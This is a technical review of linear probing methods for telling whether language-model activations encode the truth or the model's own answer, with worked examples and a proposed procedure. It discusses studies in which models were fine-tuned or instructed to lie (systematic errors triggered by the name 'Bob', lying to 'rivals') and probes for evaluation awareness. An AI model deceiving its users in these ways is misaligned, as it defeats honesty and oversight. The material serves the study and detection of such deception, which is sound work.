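In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected many answers on which a related pair of labels conflicted: whether a language model's answer was correct, and whether the model judged it correct. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters each wrote eight answers to every question. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed each answer. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "Yes" or "No" a probability of at least 70% for both answers. This left between 249 and 2,146 answers per model and subject on which the two labels conflicted.

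One of Lu's probes was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. It used activations at the last token of the answer, before the model received the question about its belief, and its training labels did not include the model's judgement. Lu fitted it on mathematics problems and tested it on questions about film actors, and vice versa. Where the model's judgement conflicted with the true label, a probe that tracked correctness would rank correct answers the model rejected above wrong answers it accepted. In all eight tests, Lu's probe tended to rank the wrong but accepted answers higher, with an AUC between 0.567 and 0.874, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

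A probe trained on correctness can end up following the model's judgement. Suppose an activation has two values. The first is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The second is 2 if the model will accept the answer and −2 if it will reject it. If the model accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, the averages for correct and wrong answers differ by 2 in the first value and 3.2 in the second. A probe that uses these differences as weights gives a score of 2 times the first value plus 3.2 times the second.

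| Answer | Activation | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | (1, 2) | 8.4 |
| Correct, rejected | (1, −2) | −4.4 |
| Wrong, accepted | (−1, 2) | 4.4 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −8.4 |

If the threshold is zero, this probe is 90% accurate at predicting correctness and wrong on every conflict. The first value alone would separate the classes perfectly, and logistic regression would find it given enough examples. Lu's result therefore applies to probes built from averages. A classifier fitted another way might do better on the same activations.

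Lu also built one direction for correctness and one for judgement, each averaged over both values of the other label. The judgement direction carried over to the other subject in all eight tests, with AUCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction ranked the conflicts worse than chance, with AUCs from 0.167 to 0.441. This may be partly because the conflicts chosen were cases in which the model was confidently mistaken about its own answer, so its activations may have contained little usable information about the truth.

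### Models with two answer patterns

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues studied models that could give the right answer but had learned to give a wrong one to some prompts. They made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 true-or-false datasets. Training rewarded the correct answer if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and a systematic mistake if it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 327 + 471 = 898 true and 327 + 471 = 798 false. Because the mistakes follow a rule, a probe cannot average them out as it can random errors.

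In the main experiment, the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's prompts, where the true label and the model's intended answer are the same, and then tested them on Bob's. A probe would follow Bob's mistakes if it had learned to predict the model's output, but not if it had learned to recognise the truth.

Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the difference between truthful and untruthful behaviour each probe recovered:

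share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC, 0.53 on average, of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and scored against the true labels. The ceiling is the AUC, 0.89, of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, and the ceiling was 0.87.

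| Linear probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on answer pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on answer pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Two methods that find a direction without labels | 66% each | 54% each |

For the probes on answer pairs, the researchers ran each prompt twice, once with each possible answer added, and gave the probe both activations. The best of these probes reached an AUC of about 0.85 on Bob's prompts. The predictions from all of the methods mostly matched the true label, although the training labels did not distinguish it from the model's output.

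Probes on middle layers matched the true labels, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer without looking at Bob's prompts. They took the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's, measured on held-out prompts like those it was trained on. Two probes trained on the same labels, with nearly the same score in training, can therefore match different labels on new prompts if they are attached to different layers.

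They also ran the test in reverse, training probes on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's labels. If the model has learned its fine-tuning well, those labels match its answers, so the probes are trained to predict its output. On Alice's prompts the model went back to correct answers, but the probes tended to keep giving Bob's. They had learned the rule behind Bob's answers rather than what the model was about to output. A probe that agrees with the model's output on one kind of prompt may therefore disagree with it on another.

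Lu's probes followed the model's judgement and those of Mallen and colleagues followed the truth, but the two results are compatible. A model that has to answer correctly for Alice must be able to compute the correct answer, and apparently it does so for Bob as well. In Lu's experiment, the truth and the model's judgement conflict on questions where the model misjudged its own answer. The training method also matters. On the hard questions, the best probe recovered 76% of the difference when Mallen and colleagues trained the models with small added matrices, and 69% when they retrained all the weights. Both figures exclude the largest model.

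The same design would work for an image classifier. A researcher could train it to give the correct class for photographs with a white border and a wrong class, chosen by a fixed rule, for photographs with a black border. Half of the test images could then belong to the disagreement set, no matter how accurate the network was on ordinary photographs.

### Instructions to answer falsely

An instruction can make a model give false answers without further training. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told language models either to assess a statement correctly or to be dishonest and assess it incorrectly. The models had to reply "True" or "False", and the table shows how often their replies matched the truth.

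| | Told to be truthful | Told to be deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain statements | 97% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, negated statements | 93% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain statements | 98% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B, negated statements | 95% | 44% |

The researchers then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the instructed answer, which is the truth under the truthful instruction and its opposite under the deceptive one. Logistic regression was most accurate in the middle and later layers. Its highest average accuracy at any layer was 77% for Llama under the truthful instruction and 71% under the deceptive one, compared with 80% and 76% for Gemma.

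These scores cannot show whether the probe detects the truth or the instructed answer. Long and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each instruction, and under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is the opposite of the truth for every statement. A probe trained to predict the instructed answer would therefore have the same boundary and accuracy as one trained to predict the truth, because swapping the two labels throughout a dataset only reverses the signs of the probe's weights.

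Long and colleagues conclude that the model preserves the factual signal under a deceptive instruction and changes its answer later. The probes support the first claim, since the truth was about as easy to decode as it was without the deceptive instruction. The probes don't show where the change happens, and Long and colleagues say that probes cannot prove it. They also describe a single hyperplane that predicts the answer under all three of their instructions, including a neutral one, but separately fitted probes don't show that one hyperplane could predict the answer under all three.

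The model's answer also sometimes differs from the instructed one. Llama gave the truthful reply to about a third of the negated statements despite its instructions. A prediction probe would need the model's replies as labels, and only the statements where the reply differed from the instructed answer would distinguish the two.

### When the training labels are identical

*The Truth Was Never Gone* works out exactly what follows when two labels never differ in training. In its main experiment, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. In every trial, the prompt also assigns a random letter to each value, so a probe cannot succeed just by predicting which letter the model will output.

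The two labels are identical on the ally trials, so a probe fitted there to either one gives the same score *s* to every new trial. On the rival trials, the two labels are opposites. The AUC is the share of correctly ranked pairs, and reversing every label turns each correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one. Therefore, on the rival trials,

AUC of *s* for the truth + AUC of *s* for the prescribed answer = 1

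An AUC of 0.006 for the truth is the same result as an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, because the two labels are opposites. Depending on which label they used, someone might conclude that the model had erased the truth or report that the probe identified the answer almost perfectly. The two AUCs sum to 1 whatever the network has learned, so checking that they do can only reveal a programming error.

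After training rewarded Gemma-2-9B for lying to rivals, the model answered every rival trial falsely. Final-layer probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. When the probe was fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the truth as the label in both, its AUC on rival trials was 1.000. The truth was still linearly readable, but the ally-fitted probe had picked up the model's answer instead.

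Fitting on both kinds of trial also doubled the number of training examples, from about 350 to 700, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. But more ally trials could not have separated the labels. The mixed probe is linear, so it can't compute the truth from the prescribed answer and the speaker's role alone, because the truth is the XOR of the two, and the activations must therefore contain some further information about the bit.

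That information may just be a copy of the prompt, which states the bit. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe on Gemma then stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe at later layers reads the result of a computation.

The identity doesn't determine which of the two labels a probe fitted on ally trials will track. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Even for Gemma, the probe might track either the prescribed answer or the model's actual answer, because the two were always the same. Distinguishing them would require trials on which the model made a mistake.

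The direction that tracked the truth more accurately also did not have more influence over the answer. When the bit was 1, an instructed model told rivals the truth between 16% and 93% of the time, depending on how strongly the ally-fitted direction was added to the activations at layer 32. Adding the mixed direction, which decoded the truth better, moved the rate only between 37% and 52%. The added vector was the same on every trial, so it may simply have favoured one answer over the other.

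### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher who compares several prompts or stages of training has to decide whether to fit a new probe for each one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested both options on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and keeping the model's weights the same throughout. The first option was to fit one probe on the ally trials of a reference instruction and apply it unchanged to the other 14 instructions. The second was to refit the probe on the ally trials of each instruction.

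| | Frozen probe | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for the truth on rival trials, 14 instructions | 0.875–1.000 | 0.080–1.000 |
| The instruction with the largest gap | 0.986 | 0.080 |
| Accuracy on held-out ally trials, same instruction | 100% | 100% |

The truth remained readable along the frozen probe's fixed direction, so the drop to 0.080 came from the refitting. The refitted probes alone would suggest that some wordings make the model hide the truth. Validation could not have revealed this problem, because both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials and differed only on trials where the true label and the network's answer differed.

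A frozen probe can also be misleading. Probes fitted on trials where the prompt states the bit scored as low as 0.282 on trials where the model had to infer it, while probes refitted on those trials reached 1.000. To a researcher using only the frozen probes, the bit's true value would have seemed to be missing. When a frozen probe scores low and a refitted one scores high, either the information has moved to another direction or the original probe had learned something else.

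### Labels visible in the text

Some labels describe the prompt as much as the model. One common design trains a probe to distinguish activations under an honest instruction from those under a deceptive one, and then uses it as a lie detector. The label records which instruction the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a formula for how often this matches whether the model lied. If the model lies at rate *d*₁ under the honest instruction and *d*₂ under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, then on trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie

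share of matching labels = ½[(1 − *d*₁) + *d*₂]

Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of the trials where it was told to be truthful and 68.8% of those where it was told to lie, so the label for the instruction matched the label for what the model did on 78.5% of trials. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its two labels matched on 100% of trials, and more trials of this kind could not have separated them.

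A control experiment replaced the model's replies with prewritten text that stated no value for the bit, so none of the replies was a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUC of 0.989 to 1.000. When both the game trials and the wording of the instructions were new, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.95. A probe can therefore do well at this task even when none of the replies is a lie.

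Another way to test for leakage is to remove the words that best predict the label. *The Illusion of Intent* does this with probes that detect malicious requests, and their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper concludes that the probes relied on vocabulary and not on intent, but that alone doesn't explain so large a fall. A probe with no useful information left should score about 0.5, whereas a score below 0.10 means that it ranked almost every pair of malicious and benign requests in the wrong order. The edited requests probably differed in some other way that the probe responded to. The vocabulary clearly mattered, but a deletion test should also delete other words for comparison.

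The layout of a prompt can also reveal the label. Researchers have used probes to argue that language models represent whether they are being evaluated, but test questions usually come in a recognisable format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly separates a prompt's format from its purpose by rewriting prompts, and finds that the probes respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and do not generalise to free-form prompts.

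A researcher can reverse a cue's usual relation to the label. True statements are usually more likely text than false ones, so a truth probe might measure only likelihood. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a report on probes for Llama 2, a researcher suggests testing on negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China." For these statements, truth correlates negatively with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gives to the text (−0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish vocabulary). A probe that measured likelihood would therefore tend to rank false statements above true ones. Truth probes often still worked well, so likelihood alone cannot explain their success.

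### A combined procedure

For the ten-class image classifier with 90% accuracy, a researcher could take 20,000 images from outside its training set and use half to fit the probes and half to test them. Each half contains about 1,000 of the network's errors. Both probes should use the same layer, images and fitting method, with the penalty on the weights tuned separately for each. The researcher then counts each probe's answers separately for the images the network got right and those it got wrong. The numbers below are invented.

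| | True-label probe | Prediction probe |
|---|---|---|
| Network right (9,000 images): shared label | 8,600 | 8,700 |
| Network wrong (1,000 images): true label | 400 | 200 |
| Network wrong: the network's answer | 250 | 600 |
| Network wrong: some third class | 350 | 200 |
| **Accuracy** | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| **Agreement** | 88.5% | 93.0% |

The probes' accuracies differ by one percentage point, but the prediction probe repeats 60% of the network's errors (95% interval about 57% to 63%), while the true-label probe repeats 25%.

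The researcher needs the same counts for the input baseline and the untrained baseline. As another baseline, the researcher can keep the first network's activations but take the labels from a second network, trained the same way from different random weights. If a probe on the first network's activations predicts the second network's errors as well as the first network's, the probe is probably detecting images that both networks tend to misclassify. The comparison is clearest on images that only one network gets wrong.

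If the results clearly exceed these baselines, the two probes' answers on the network's errors can form several patterns.

| On the network's errors | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|
| The true-label probe gives the true label, and the prediction probe repeats the error | The layer separates the true classes, and a different linear boundary reproduces the network's answers. A network that relies on the setting of a photograph instead of the animal would give this result. |
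| Both probes give the true label | The classes are separable, but the errors follow no linear pattern at this layer. Later layers may introduce them. |
| Both probes repeat the error | The misclassified images already lie among those of the wrong class, so the error probably arose at this layer or earlier. |
| The true-label probe gives neither label consistently, and the prediction probe repeats the error | The network's answer is linearly readable on these images, but the true class is not. |
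| Neither probe gives either label consistently | A linear probe cannot read either label on these images, or it had too few examples to learn how. |

Repeating the counts at several layers helps show where the errors arise. Suppose the true-label probe corrects 60% of the network's errors at a middle layer and 15% at the last layer, while the share of errors that the prediction probe repeats rises from 20% to nearly 100%. Then the layers in between have made the true class harder to read on those images and the network's wrong answer easier to read. If the true-label probe instead corrects 60% at both layers, the separation remains at the last layer, and the final layer's weights are the more likely source of the errors.
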